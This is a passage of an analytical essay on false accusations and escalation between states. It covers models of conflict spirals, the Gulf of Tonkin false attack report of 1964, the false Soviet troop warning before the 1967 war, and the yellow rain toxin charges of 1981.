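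Baliga and colleagues point out in their conclusion that if B attacks A, and A wrongly blames C and retaliates, C may strike A in turn and the fighting may spread. But if C cannot tell who hit it, it may do nothing, and misattribution might then act as a "firewall against global escalation". This seems plausible for a secret cyberattack but much less so for an air strike. The drawback is that a target learns very little about what it should stop doing from a punishment that nobody can trace. Without a known culprit, C may also blame a fourth party.

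### How a spiral can end by itself

In *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model two groups that face each other over many generations. Each group prefers peace if the other is peaceful, but suspects that the other may be a group that will always fight. Peaceful acts sometimes look hostile. People know little about the past, so those born into a conflict cannot tell which group began it.

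A misreading starts a spiral, because each new generation sees hostility and responds to it. But the longer the two groups have been dealing with each other, the less a current conflict tells anyone about the other side's nature. Some illustrative numbers, which are not theirs, show how this works. Say there is a 20% chance that the other group is incurably hostile, in which case it fights from the start. If both groups are well-meaning, there is a 5% chance each year that a misreading sets off a conflict that then keeps itself going. Someone who sees fighting, and doesn't know when it began, should think as follows:

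| Years since the groups first met | Chance that two well-meaning groups are fighting by now | Chance that the other group is incurably hostile, given the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 83% |
| 6 | 26% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
| 50 | 92% | 21% |

Fighting is strong evidence of hostility in the first year but hardly any after 50 years, because by then nearly any two groups would have started fighting by mistake. If a generation is willing to risk a peaceful gesture when the chance that the other side is incurably hostile falls below half, it would make one in the sixth year. If the other side is well-meaning and reads the gesture correctly, it responds in kind, and the spiral ends until another misreading starts a new one.

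This kind of recovery needs time and a conflict that both sides can survive. If the first exchange leads to a nuclear war, or to a weapons programme that nobody can undo, no later generation gets to reconsider. Recovery also depends on doubt about the past. A government that knows from careful records that it never broke the agreement will find it harder to recover than one that has forgotten how the quarrel began, unless it also allows that its rival may have made an honest mistake.

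## The Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 and retaliation for an attack that did not happen

In August 1964, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam's naval bases. North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August, and North Vietnam's government could have understood a reprisal for that. But the United States was retaliating for a supposed second attack on the night of 4 August, which did not happen. The North Vietnamese navy was salvaging damaged boats that night.

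North Vietnam and the United States observed unwritten limits on fighting each other, but those limits were already weakening. North Vietnam was sending men and weapons to a communist insurgency in South Vietnam, but had held back the regular units of its army. The United States armed and advised the South Vietnamese forces, but had never openly attacked the North. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, President Lyndon Johnson had approved covert naval commando raids on the northern coast in January 1964. Americans planned the raids and trained the crews, who were mostly South Vietnamese. American destroyers with listening equipment also patrolled the coast, partly to provoke the defences and record how they reacted.

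The most detailed account of what followed is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study Robert Hanyok wrote for a classified journal in 2001. Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. His study drew on 122 intelligence reports, whereas the official version of events rested on 15.

### The attack of 2 August

On the night of 30 July, commandos fired on two North Vietnamese islands, Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The destroyer USS Maddox was patrolling the same coast, and its crew apparently knew nothing of the raids. By the morning of 2 August, NSA had learned from radio traffic that the North Vietnamese were preparing to repel further raids, and that the raids might lead them to treat the patrol more harshly. It warned commands across the region but not the Maddox.

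That afternoon three torpedo boats chased the Maddox. The ship fired three warning shots at about 15:05, although the Johnson administration insisted that the boats had fired first. The Maddox and jets from the carrier Ticonderoga drove the boats off, damaging all three and killing at least four of their sailors. The only damage to the Maddox was a single bullet hole.

The attack may have been a mistake. Naval headquarters in Haiphong had written an order not to fight by day, but it went out two hours late, at about the same time as an order to attack. Hanyok thinks the boats' commander followed the attack order because it carried the later time. American intercepts showed the conflicting orders, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. Johnson sent a protest note warning of "grave consequences" if there was another attack, but did not retaliate.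 He also announced that the patrol would continue with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy.

Around midnight on 3 August, commandos shelled a radar station at Vinh Son. Hanoi falsely accused the two destroyers of taking part, although its navy had lost track of them hours earlier. This was a day before the United States made its own false accusation against North Vietnam.

### The night of 4 August

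These times are local to the Gulf, which Hanyok puts twelve hours ahead of Washington:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | An American listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, warns of a possible attack on the destroyers |
| 21:34 | The Maddox's radar shows something approaching at nearly 40 knots |
| 21:40 | The destroyers open fire. At almost the same moment, Phu Bai reports that the torpedo boat it had suspected needs a tow |
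| 22:42 | The North Vietnamese navy logs a message about losses |
| 23:35 | The supposed battle ends |
| 00:54 | Captain John Herrick, commanding from the Maddox, reports "many doubts" |
| About 02:00 | Johnson approves air strikes |
| 02:33 | NSA issues a translation of the message about losses, which officials take for a report on the battle |
| 10:30 | Aircraft leave the Ticonderoga to bomb North Vietnamese bases |

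The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at what may have been thirteen boats, and the crews counted over two dozen torpedoes. James Stockdale, a pilot circling overhead, later wrote that he had seen "nothing but black sea and American firepower". Herrick still thought there had been an attempted ambush at the beginning, but he reported that the Maddox had never positively identified a boat and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning. Johnson had approved the strikes before it was light enough to search.

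In his television address that night, *Gulf of Tonkin Response* (1964), Johnson told Americans that hostile vessels had attacked two destroyers with torpedoes and that at least two of the attacking boats had probably sunk. On 7 August, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which authorised him to take "all necessary measures" against further aggression. Only two senators opposed it. Johnson later cited the resolution as his authority for the huge escalation of 1965, as the historian Edwin Moïse points out in *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (2019).

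### How the evidence went wrong

Phu Bai had intercepted part of a message telling three boats to get ready for what its analysts translated as "military operations". The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, and the message named no target. A US Navy station in the Philippines translated the same message as being about refuelling, but gave it a lower priority, so its version came out two hours after the shooting had stopped. Herrick thought the listeners had overheard a plan to attack him, and didn't know that the warning was an interpretation.

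The crews were expecting an attack and mistook radar and sonar signals for one. Moïse attributes the radar contacts to weather, birds or American aircraft. Each time a destroyer swerved to avoid a supposed torpedo, its sonar picked up the noise of its own propellers reflecting off its rudder, which sounded like another torpedo, so the ship swerved again. Herrick and his officers eventually worked this out.

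NSA combined two North Vietnamese messages into the one that impressed Washington most. In the first, according to the station in the Philippines, the North Vietnamese had shot at two aircraft and "sacrificed two comrades", which probably referred to the fighting on 2 August. The second described enemy aircraft falling into the sea. Hanyok believes that watchers on the coast had seen the flares and star shells the Americans were using to try to light up their attackers. NSA also changed "comrades" to "ships", and the result seemed to match Herrick's report of sunken boats. But the North Vietnamese had logged the first message almost an hour before the supposed battle ended, and somebody must have written it even earlier, but NSA's translation left out the time.

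Late in the afternoon in Washington, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened. Two were sightings of lights, one was the opinion of Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, and the other two both came from NSA's merged translation, which is the error described earlier of counting one alarm twice. The radar and sonar reports were not independent either, because the crews interpreted them with Phu Bai's warning in mind.

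The real attack also made the false one easier to believe because, Moïse says, it left the sailors expecting torpedo boats. In the earlier base-rate calculation, raising the chance of a violation before any alarm from 2% to 50% would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 25% to 94%.

Johnson had in effect followed the two-defection rule from the laboratory experiments. That rule protects against error as long as mistakes occur at random, but in the Gulf the first attack made the Americans more likely to imagine a second.

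The Americans had good evidence against an attack on 4 August, but they did not look for what was missing from their intercepts. On 2 August they had intercepted tracking reports, attack orders and messages between the boats and the shore, but on 4 August they intercepted nothing of the kind. The patrol boats that NSA proposed as substitute attackers carried no torpedoes, and would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour to reach the place where the Maddox first detected them. The only raiders known to have been at sea that night were commandos on their way to shell another North Vietnamese island, and the Joint Chiefs approved an order recalling them.

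### When the error became known

At about two in the afternoon Washington time, before the aircraft took off, Sharp telephoned the Pentagon to say that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful. Ray Cline, a deputy director of the CIA, later recalled that he and his colleagues knew the navy's reports were bad but had orders to pass on the facts without commenting on the evidence. The head of the NSA division concerned seems to have been sceptical by the morning of 5 August. According to Hanyok, Johnson remarked a few days later that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish".

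Even so, navy and Defense Department reviews in August supported the claim of an attack, and an NSA summary said the intercepts proved it "irrefutably". In October, the NSA compiled a chronology from only six of the 59 intelligence products relevant to 4 August, leaving out the reports about salvaging the boats. This chronology later became the main source for the agency's answers to Congress.

Moïse concludes that the original report was a mistake, not a lie to justify escalation. Hanyok agrees that the first errors were honest, but finds that NSA staff deliberately skewed the summaries they issued from late on 4 August. He found no sign that they were giving in to pressure from the administration. He thinks they believed the attack had happened and explained away contrary evidence. That would make them sincere accusers who protected their mistake from correction, a possibility that the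 simple models of misperception leave out. Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, accepted in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that Hanyok had strengthened the case that no attack occurred, but disputed other statements in the study. Hanyok (2006) replied.

The public learned the truth slowly. Within a few years, magazine articles exposed inconsistencies in the crews' accounts. At a Senate hearing in 1968, McNamara called the signals intelligence "unimpeachable", but many senators who had seen the chronology were unconvinced. In 1972 NSA's deputy director admitted to a Senate official that the crucial intercept might refer to the events of 2 August. The first edition of Moïse's book came out in 1996, but NSA did not release Hanyok's study until 2005. Senior NSA officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq, according to a New York Times report quoted by the National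 Security Archive.

### What Hanoi made of the bombing

Hanoi had reason to see the bombing as unprovoked aggression. Zhai (2014), in *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965*, recounts that on 17 June a Canadian diplomat brought Prime Minister Pham Van Dong a message from Washington that the United States was ready to put increasing military pressure on the North unless it reduced or ended its support for the insurgency. Pham refused. When American aircraft arrived seven weeks later, Hanoi could easily have concluded that Washington was carrying out its threat and that its claim of a torpedo boat attack was a pretext.

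The American government reasoned in much the same way about North Vietnam. On 6 August, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, said that the attacks "defy rational explanation except as part of a larger pattern", which he described as communist aggression throughout the region (Stevenson 1964). He does not seem to have considered that one of the attacks might make no sense because it had not happened.

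On 13 August, Le Duan, who led the Vietnamese communist party, met Mao Zedong in Beijing and they compared intelligence. A note to the University of Maryland's *Discussion between Mao Zedong and Pham Van Dong* (1964) records their conversation. Le Duan confirmed that the commander on the spot had decided on the attack of 2 August. Mao told him that, according to Chinese intelligence, the incident of 4 August was not intentional and came from "the Americans' mistaken judgment, based on wrong information". Mao added that since nobody wanted a war, there would not be one.

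This was close to the truth, and it reached Hanoi within nine days. Hanoi now had grounds to treat the bombing as an honest mistake and not respond. But the note does not record whether Le Duan believed the explanation, and neither ally relied on it. Zhai reports that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had already cabled Hanoi on 5 August, telling it to "be prepared to fight". China put forces near the border on alert and sent about 15 fighter jets.

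North Vietnam's decision that autumn to send regular army units south is the best candidate for counter-retaliation. The argument for a connection is that if the Americans would bomb the North even when it had done nothing, holding back its army no longer kept it safe, so it might as well try to win in the South before American troops arrived.

The record of Mao's conversation with Pham on 5 October only weakly supports this argument. Mao mentioned a plan to send a division south, which he had heard about from Le Duan, and advised Pham to choose the moment carefully. If Le Duan described the plan at their August meeting, as seems likely, it existed within eight days of the bombing and may well have been older. The party had already voted in December 1963 for a larger war, hoping to overwhelm the South Vietnamese army before the United States could intervene. Pham told Mao that the leadership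 wanted to confine the conflict to a "special war", fought by South Vietnamese troops with American help, and avoid provoking the United States into a wider one. In the published record, neither man presents the division as a response to the air strikes. The bombing may have hastened its departure, but a government seeking revenge is unlikely to have been so anxious to avoid provoking the United States.

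### Cause or occasion

The argument that the error merely provided an occasion for escalation rests largely on what both governments were doing beforehand. By June 1964, American planners had selected 98 targets in the North for possible bombing, and William Bundy, a senior State Department official, had drafted a resolution giving the president the powers that Congress granted in August. Prados (2004), in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, argues from White House tapes that Johnson and McNamara were ready to escalate even on doubtful intelligence. Moïse considers the attack report a sincere mistake, but also places it in the context of both sides' preparations for escalation that year.

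Asselin (2005), in *Hanoi and Americanization of the War in Vietnam*, uses Vietnamese party documents to dispute that Hanoi wanted the larger war. As late as 2 January 1965, its leaders were calling for great efforts to prevent one. They tried and failed to rein in the southern guerrillas, who attacked an American base at Pleiku on 7 February, killing eight Americans. In Asselin's account, this real attack triggered sustained American bombing and, later, the deployment of combat troops. Hanoi's plan to send a division south suggests it was less passive than this, though it could have wanted both to conquer the South and to avoid fighting the Americans.

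The best evidence for giving the error more weight is that Johnson had shelved Bundy's resolution in June because he wanted to look moderate before the November election. The supposed attack let him present the same powers as a measure to keep the peace. The strikes also set a precedent. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, there was a general understanding in Washington by early autumn that gradually increasing strikes on the North should begin at some later, unspecified date, but it never became a decision.

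On 10 September, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 314* (1964), the White House ordered the patrols to resume farther from the coast and to keep clearly apart from the commando raids. A second false alarm followed on 18 September, when two other destroyers, the Morton and the Edwards, fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs began preparing another reprisal but also ordered a search for debris. The search found not even an oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate. A false alarm was therefore not enough to produce air strikes, even though Johnson now had the authority to order them. The pause to look for wreckage, which Herrick had suggested in August, may explain why he held back. He may also have had less need of an incident once he had his resolution.

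Six months passed between the August bombing and the start of the sustained campaign, so the bombing did not set off a continuous exchange of attacks. If Johnson had known the truth on 4 August, he would have had no new attack to punish that week. He could have waited for a real one. Hanyok mentions two before the end of the year, at the Bien Hoa air base on 1 November and at an officers' quarters in Saigon on Christmas Eve. War in 1965 would still have been likely. But Bien Hoa was attacked only two days before the election, so a vote in Congress based on either attack would probably have come after the election, and it is hard to know whether Congress would have given Johnson such broad powers with so little debate.

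## The Middle East in May 1967 and a false report of troop concentrations

In August 1964 the Johnson administration bombed North Vietnam before properly checking whether there had been an attack. Egypt's government had a better way to check the report it received on 13 May 1967, when the Soviet Union said that Israel was massing troops to invade Syria, Egypt's ally. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and reported on 15 May that he had found no sign of the troops. Egypt still moved its army towards Israel, made UN peacekeepers leave the border and closed a strait to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel attacked, and within six days it had captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank from Jordan and the Golan Heights from Syria.

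### The arrangements of 1957

In 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Israel occupied the Sinai peninsula, the desert between its border and the Suez Canal. Israel withdrew under American and Soviet pressure, and by March 1957 the two countries had settled into a restraint regime. A UN Emergency Force, with about 3,400 troops by 1967, patrolled the border. Egypt kept its troops out of a buffer zone and let Israeli ships through the Strait of Tiran, the only way from the port of Eilat to the open sea. Israel stayed out of Sinai but warned that it would treat any closure of the strait as a cause for war.

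In *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1967), the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, explained that the peacekeepers needed Egypt's consent to stay. Israel had refused to have them on its side of the line, so they stood only on Egyptian-controlled territory. They had no right to keep Egyptian soldiers out of the buffer zone, which depended on a voluntary pledge by local Egyptian authorities. In 1956 Thant's predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, had asked Egypt to promise not to withdraw its consent until the force had finished its task, and Egypt had declined. Only 32 men guarded the strait, but according to the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967) of 26 May, nobody had interfered with shipping there since March 1957.

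The arrangements did not cover Israel's border with Syria. The two countries fought over farming rights in a demilitarised zone, Palestinian guerrillas crossed into Israel to carry out sabotage, and Israel answered with reprisal raids. On 7 April 1967, Israeli aircraft struck deeper into Syria than ever before. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, and other Arab governments criticised it for doing nothing.

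### The warning and the check

In *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, Elbahtimy finds from Egyptian records that the Soviet warning reached Cairo through at least three channels. Soviet officials gave it to Anwar Sadat, the speaker of Egypt's parliament, who was passing through Moscow, and also to Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry. All three messages came from the same government, so they did not corroborate one another. In a speech to air force officers on 22 May, President Gamal Abdel Nasser said he had learned that Israel had placed 11 to 13 brigades on the Syrian border, north and south of Lake Tiberias, and meant to attack from 17 May (Nasser 1967, *The Six-Day War*).

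The CIA study *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), which draws on an intercepted Egyptian message, shows that the Soviets also told Egypt to be prepared but to stay calm and not be drawn into fighting. Nasser did not mention this advice.

The warning was easy to believe. On 12 May Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had threatened Syria with severe action if the guerrilla raids continued, and Nasser understood Israeli leaders to have said that they would occupy Damascus. But there was also reason to doubt the warning, because Soviet officials or newspapers had made similar claims in May 1966, October 1966 and February 1967, and a UN investigation had found nothing to support the October claim.

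General Mohamed Fawzi, the chief of staff, went to Damascus on 14 May. Richard Parker, who was political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo during the crisis, quotes Fawzi's memoirs in *The June War* (1992). Fawzi told Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, who ran the armed forces, that there was no sign of the Israeli troops, and that the Syrians were not at the level of alert he would have expected if they thought an invasion was imminent. Amer showed no reaction, and Fawzi began to suspect that Israeli troops were not the main reason for Egypt's mobilisation. UN observers on the border found no concentrations either, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967) to the Security Council, dated 19 May.

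This should have been close to conclusive, because ten or more brigades are hard to hide. Suppose an invasion had seemed as likely as not, and an observer had a 90% chance of noticing the preparations. If one observer found nothing, the probability of an invasion would fall to about 9%, and if a second, independent observer also found nothing, it would fall to about 1%.

### How each step made the next harder to avoid

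Egypt began moving troops into Sinai on 14 May, before Fawzi had reported. Amer's order, in *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* (1967), gave "huge Israeli troop concentrations" as the reason. He later told the Soviets that he had meant to deter Israel from attacking Syria. A precedent from 1960 was encouraging. During another scare on the Syrian border that year, Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, caught Israel off guard and avoided a war.

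Egypt could still have stepped back with little loss. Parker points out that on 15 or 16 May, it could have announced that its troops had dissuaded Israel from attacking, and taken the credit. A false alarm makes this kind of exit easy, because when no attack comes, observers can't easily tell whether it was deterred or never planned.

At 10 p.m. on 16 May, an Egyptian brigadier brought the UN commander a letter from Fawzi. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Fawzi asked the UN to remove its observation posts along the border. Thant replied that Egypt had the right to withdraw its consent, but that if it formally did so, he would pull the entire force out of Sinai and Gaza. Egypt now had to drop its demand or lose the whole buffer. On 18 May, after its soldiers had pushed UN sentries out of several posts, Egypt asked for full withdrawal.

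On the first night, before Thant replied, the brigadier told the UN commander that Egyptian forces must have Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the strait, at once. So somebody in Cairo already wanted it, though Mohamed Heikal, a newspaper publisher close to Nasser, later argued that Thant's reply had forced Egypt to take it over.

Egypt could argue that the peacekeepers had to leave so that it could come quickly to Syria's aid. Nasser's Jordanian rivals had also been accusing him of hiding behind the UN, and asking the force to stay would have proved them right. Thant wanted to ask Nasser to reconsider, but Egypt's foreign minister warned that Nasser would sternly rebuff the appeal. Earlier on 18 May, before Egypt's formal request arrived, Thant had raised the idea of stationing the force on the Israeli side of the border, which Israel's representative called entirely unacceptable. Many people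 accused Thant of giving in too fast. He replied that Egyptian troops had already made the buffer useless by moving up to the line, and that two of the countries supplying soldiers were going to withdraw them anyway.

Once Egyptian troops held Sharm el-Sheikh, Israeli ships would have to pass within range of their guns. Nasser had to stop the ships or be seen to let them through, and on 22 May he announced that the Strait of Tiran was closed to them. "Under no circumstances can we permit the Israeli flag to pass," he told air force officers. He made the announcement while Thant was on his way to Cairo to mediate, and later told him he had thought it better to do so before the visit than after it.

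Egypt had now ended two of the 1957 arrangements, although Israel, which it had accused, had broken none of them. Backing down would have meant publicly breaking a vow made only days earlier.

### Why the truth stopped mattering

Nobody has established whether Nasser knew what Fawzi had found. Nasser told the officers on 22 May that his information was definite, and he cited the Soviet warning again when he offered to resign on 9 June, after the defeat. The CIA study concludes that he apparently believed the warning. But the Israeli, American and UN denials were available to him, and he doesn't seem to have wanted to look into them. By then he trusted very little that Washington told him.

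One explanation is that the report was only a pretext. Fawzi wrote that Nasser and Amer had both told him before 1967 that they wanted to use any regional or international crisis to get rid of the UN force. Nasser's speeches are inconsistent about whether he had a plan. On 22 May he said that Egypt had had no plan before 13 May. Four days later, he told trade unionists that he had been waiting for the right time to carry out a plan, and that the time came when Israel threatened Syria. Parker finds it just as plausible that Nasser and Amer blundered into the confrontation and that the acclaim for their first moves led them further than they had intended. Most of the testimony from their associates supports the view that they improvised.

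Public commitments can keep a leader going in either case. Suppose that he gains 4 if he stands firm and the rival gives way, and loses 6 if standing firm leads to war. If the rival gives way with probability q, he should stand firm when

4q − 6(1 − q) > −(cost of backing down).

A leader who has made no public promise can back down without loss, so he should stand firm only if he is more than 60% confident that the rival will give way. If breaking a public promise would mean a loss of 3, the threshold falls to 30%. If he also thinks that his army can hold its own, so that a war would mean a loss of 1 instead of 6, he should stand firm even if war is certain. None of this depends on whether the original accusation was true, so correcting it would not change his decision.

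Nasser seems to have been in roughly this position. According to Parker, accounts of how likely he thought war was when he closed the strait range from 50% to 100%, though the CIA study suggests that he privately expected Israel to do nothing. He badly overestimated his army. In December 1966 Egypt's director of operations had reported that the army would not be ready to fight Israel while a third of it was fighting in Yemen. The report went to Amer, who apparently did nothing with it, and Nasser said after the defeat that Amer had misled him.

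The Soviets tried to persuade Egypt to settle for what it had already gained. In the Egyptian minutes that Elbahtimy quotes, Premier Alexei Kosygin asked Egypt's war minister, Shams Badran, on 26 May, "Politically, you prevailed. Militarily you prevailed. What do you want now?" Badran answered that Egypt wanted nothing more. But stopping there would have left the strait closed, and the CIA study found no sign that Moscow ever asked Nasser to reopen it. In a secret speech after the war, Brezhnev (1967), in *On Soviet Policy following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East*, said Badran had indicated that Egypt would accommodate Israel over the strait. If so, Egypt was more flexible in private than Nasser could be in public.

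### Israel's decision to strike

Israel mobilised its reserves only after Egypt had begun its build-up, so the false report that Israel was massing troops helped cause an actual mobilisation. By 26 May, Israeli forces were close to full strength.

Israel's leaders faced an Egyptian army on the border and a closed strait. Nasser had also said on 26 May that if Israel attacked Egypt or Syria, Egypt's basic objective would be to destroy Israel. The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), written on 3 June, describes a rapidly growing belief in Israel that it must soon strike or get cast-iron guarantees from the West. Israel's army consisted largely of reservists, whom the economy could not spare for long. Each side's aircraft were also vulnerable to a surprise attack, which created the crisis instability that Schelling describes. Amer had proposed hitting the Israeli air force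 first. Nasser turned him down and promised Thant that Egypt would not start a war, but Israel could not be sure he would keep his word.

American officials thought Israel was in much less danger than it appeared. The History News Network quotes President Johnson telling the Israeli foreign minister on 26 May, "You will whip the hell out of them." But Israel too had made a public commitment. It could probably have survived backing down, but it would have lost access to the strait, and nobody would have taken its next warning seriously.

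Johnson sent Eshkol four messages asking him not to attack, and Israeli memoirs suggest that American pressure delayed the war by about a week. Egypt's vice-president was about to travel to Washington for talks when Israel bombed Egypt's airfields on the morning of 5 June. Brezhnev put Arab losses in that first strike at 270 aircraft destroyed or damaged. Israel initially told the Americans that Egyptian tanks had advanced at dawn. Harold Saunders, a White House official, later wrote in a memorandum that it soon became clear Israel had launched "a pre-emptive strike, pure and simple" (reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*). Reiter counts the war as one of three pre-emptive wars.

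The war led at once to another false accusation. Israel had flown twice as many sorties as Egypt's planners thought it could, and Nasser and Amer concluded that American aircraft must have taken part. This could have been far more dangerous than the first mistake, because the clearest promise Moscow had made to the Arabs was to help them if the United States intervened. The Soviet press repeated the charge several times, but the Soviet government never officially accepted it. Within hours of the first strike, Moscow had contacted Washington on the hotline, probably in part to avoid an accidental clash.

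### What the Soviets were doing

Soviet officials whom Parker interviewed in Moscow in 1990 blamed incompetence. They said their intelligence service really had received such a report, but nobody had evaluated it properly, and senior people believed it because it fitted their view of Israel. They said they had passed it to Egypt as a friendly gesture. Brezhnev's speech supports their account. He told the Central Committee that reports of a coming Israeli attack had arrived in mid-May and that the Politburo had decided to warn Egypt and Syria. He also called some of Egypt's later steps ill-advised and complained that Nasser had not told Moscow about the blockade beforehand. But he was defending his policy after a humiliating defeat. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* explains that scholars who disagree about the Soviet role have also relied on different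 versions of the speech.

According to the CIA study, the Soviets more likely exaggerated or invented the report. They may have feared a smaller Israeli raid and hoped that a firm Egyptian commitment to Syria would prevent it, or they may have wanted to frighten the Syrians into restraining the guerrillas. Egypt and Syria had signed their defence pact less than a month after the false claim of October 1966, so Moscow had reason to think such a warning was useful and fairly safe. Alternatively, the Soviets may have obtained a real Israeli contingency plan and passed it on as if Israel were about to carry it out.

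The case for deliberate provocation is weaker. Its best direct evidence is an American intelligence report from June 1967, in which a "medium-level Soviet official" said Moscow had wanted to create another trouble spot for the United States besides Vietnam. Parker doubts the official was senior enough to know. A government that wanted a war would also have had little reason to advise Egypt to stay calm. Egyptian accounts of the talks in late May describe the Soviets as nervous, and one deputy foreign minister pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war. But that evidence concerns what Moscow wanted after Egypt had closed the strait, and cannot establish what it believed on 13 May.

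Exaggeration seems to fit the record best, because the Soviets had made the same claim several times and showed little interest in checking it. Israel may instead have planted the rumour to intimidate Syria, as some writers have suggested, though Parker could not get Israeli sources to confirm it.

### Whether war was coming anyway

Karsh, in *The Inevitable Conflict*, rejects the conventional view that the war was an accident set off by the Soviet warning. Much of the evidence about Syria supports him. The guerrilla raids were continuing, the Syrian government would not or could not stop them, and Western correspondents in Israel expected Israel to strike sooner or later. Parker, who does not think anybody planned the war, agrees that another Arab-Israeli war looked inevitable eventually, but he emphasizes that it looked likely to come later rather than sooner.

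An Israeli raid on Syria need not have led to war with Egypt, however. Egypt had stayed out on 7 April, and it thought its pact with Syria covered only a full-scale attack, not reprisal raids. A raid was likely, but the false report warned of an imminent invasion, the one thing that obliged Nasser to act. Israel's head of military intelligence had expected Egypt to avoid a war while its troops were stuck in Yemen. When a general asked how he could rule one out before 1970, he conceded only that things might deteriorate.

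If Nasser had known and accepted on 13 May that the report was false, he would have had no reason to move his army that week. He might have found another occasion to expel the UN force, as Fawzi's account suggests, and the next large Israeli raid would have put him under the same pressure to prove himself. But it took a serious threat to start the sequence that led from Sinai to the strait, and he would have been freer to stop if he had not yet promised the public anything.

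## The yellow rain accusation of 1981 and the treaties against toxin weapons

In a speech in West Berlin in September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of chemical warfare in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and said that tests had found fungal poisons in samples from Southeast Asia. The charge was hard to check because it concerned attacks on remote villages in countries that kept investigators out. In 1967, by contrast, Egypt could send a general to look for the troops that Israel had supposedly massed. Refugees called the substance yellow rain, and the samples they handed in turned out to be the droppings of wild honeybees. But the Soviet Union did have a huge secret biological weapons programme, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the same treaty that the alleged toxin attacks would have broken.

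### Two treaties without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids using poisonous gases, similar liquids and materials, and bacteriological weapons in war, but it does not forbid owning them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons, or helping anyone else develop them. It also covers toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

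Bowman (1983), in a brief for the US Congress, explains why the Biological Weapons Convention mattered more in this case than the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet Union had accepted the protocol only towards other states that had ratified it, and Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan had not. All of them had ratified the convention, so supplying toxin weapons to an ally would clearly have been a violation.

The convention had no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. The United States never made a formal complaint. Its officials expected a veto, which would have embarrassed Moscow but might also have made the matter seem closed.

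### The charge and the evidence for it

Most of the reports came from the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands whom the CIA had secretly recruited to fight the communists. After the communists won in 1975, many Hmong went on fighting and came under heavy attack, and tens of thousands fled to Thailand. Some told American diplomats that aircraft had sprayed them with poison. Cambodians fighting a Vietnamese invasion told similar stories, as did Afghans fighting Soviet troops. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) lists at least 6,500 reported deaths in Laos and 981 in Cambodia up to the end of 1981. The State Department counted another 3,042 deaths in Afghanistan.

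The symptoms, which included heavy internal bleeding, did not match those caused by any known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, noticed that they resembled the effects of trichothecenes, toxins produced by moulds that grow on grain. The next month, Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota found three trichothecenes in leaves and a twig from Cambodia, and Haig made his speech a few weeks later. Mirocha later reported the toxins in blood and urine from alleged victims. A chemist at Rutgers University tested a sample that ABC News had obtained and found the toxins, along with a synthetic compound that might have helped to spread them.

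In an estimate of February 1982, American intelligence analysts admitted that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing". Bowman's brief, last updated in September 1983, described the evidence of chemical and toxin weapons as very strong.

The testimony, samples and laboratory results depended on one another, so their apparent agreement made the case look stronger than it was. The people who gave the testimony also supplied the samples, the symptoms they reported had suggested which toxins to look for, and nearly all the positive results came from one laboratory. American officials had made a similar mistake over the Gulf of Tonkin incident when they counted one merged intercept as two pieces of evidence.

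A group of UN experts also investigated, but Laos and Afghanistan refused them entry and they did not feel safe enough to enter Cambodia. They reported in December 1982 that they could neither call the charges proven nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence. The American delegation complained that the experts' standards of evidence were self-defeating.

### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined 100 or more yellow samples, and all of them were mostly pollen. In November 1982 Watson told reporters that the pollen was part of the weapon, which she called "a very clever, clever mixture". She said dust of that size would stay in the lungs and carry the toxins with it.

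Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, point out that the dried spots did not tend to turn into floating dust. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, led the scientific opposition to the charge, so he is hardly neutral, but much of his and Robinson's evidence comes from the American government's own declassified telegrams.

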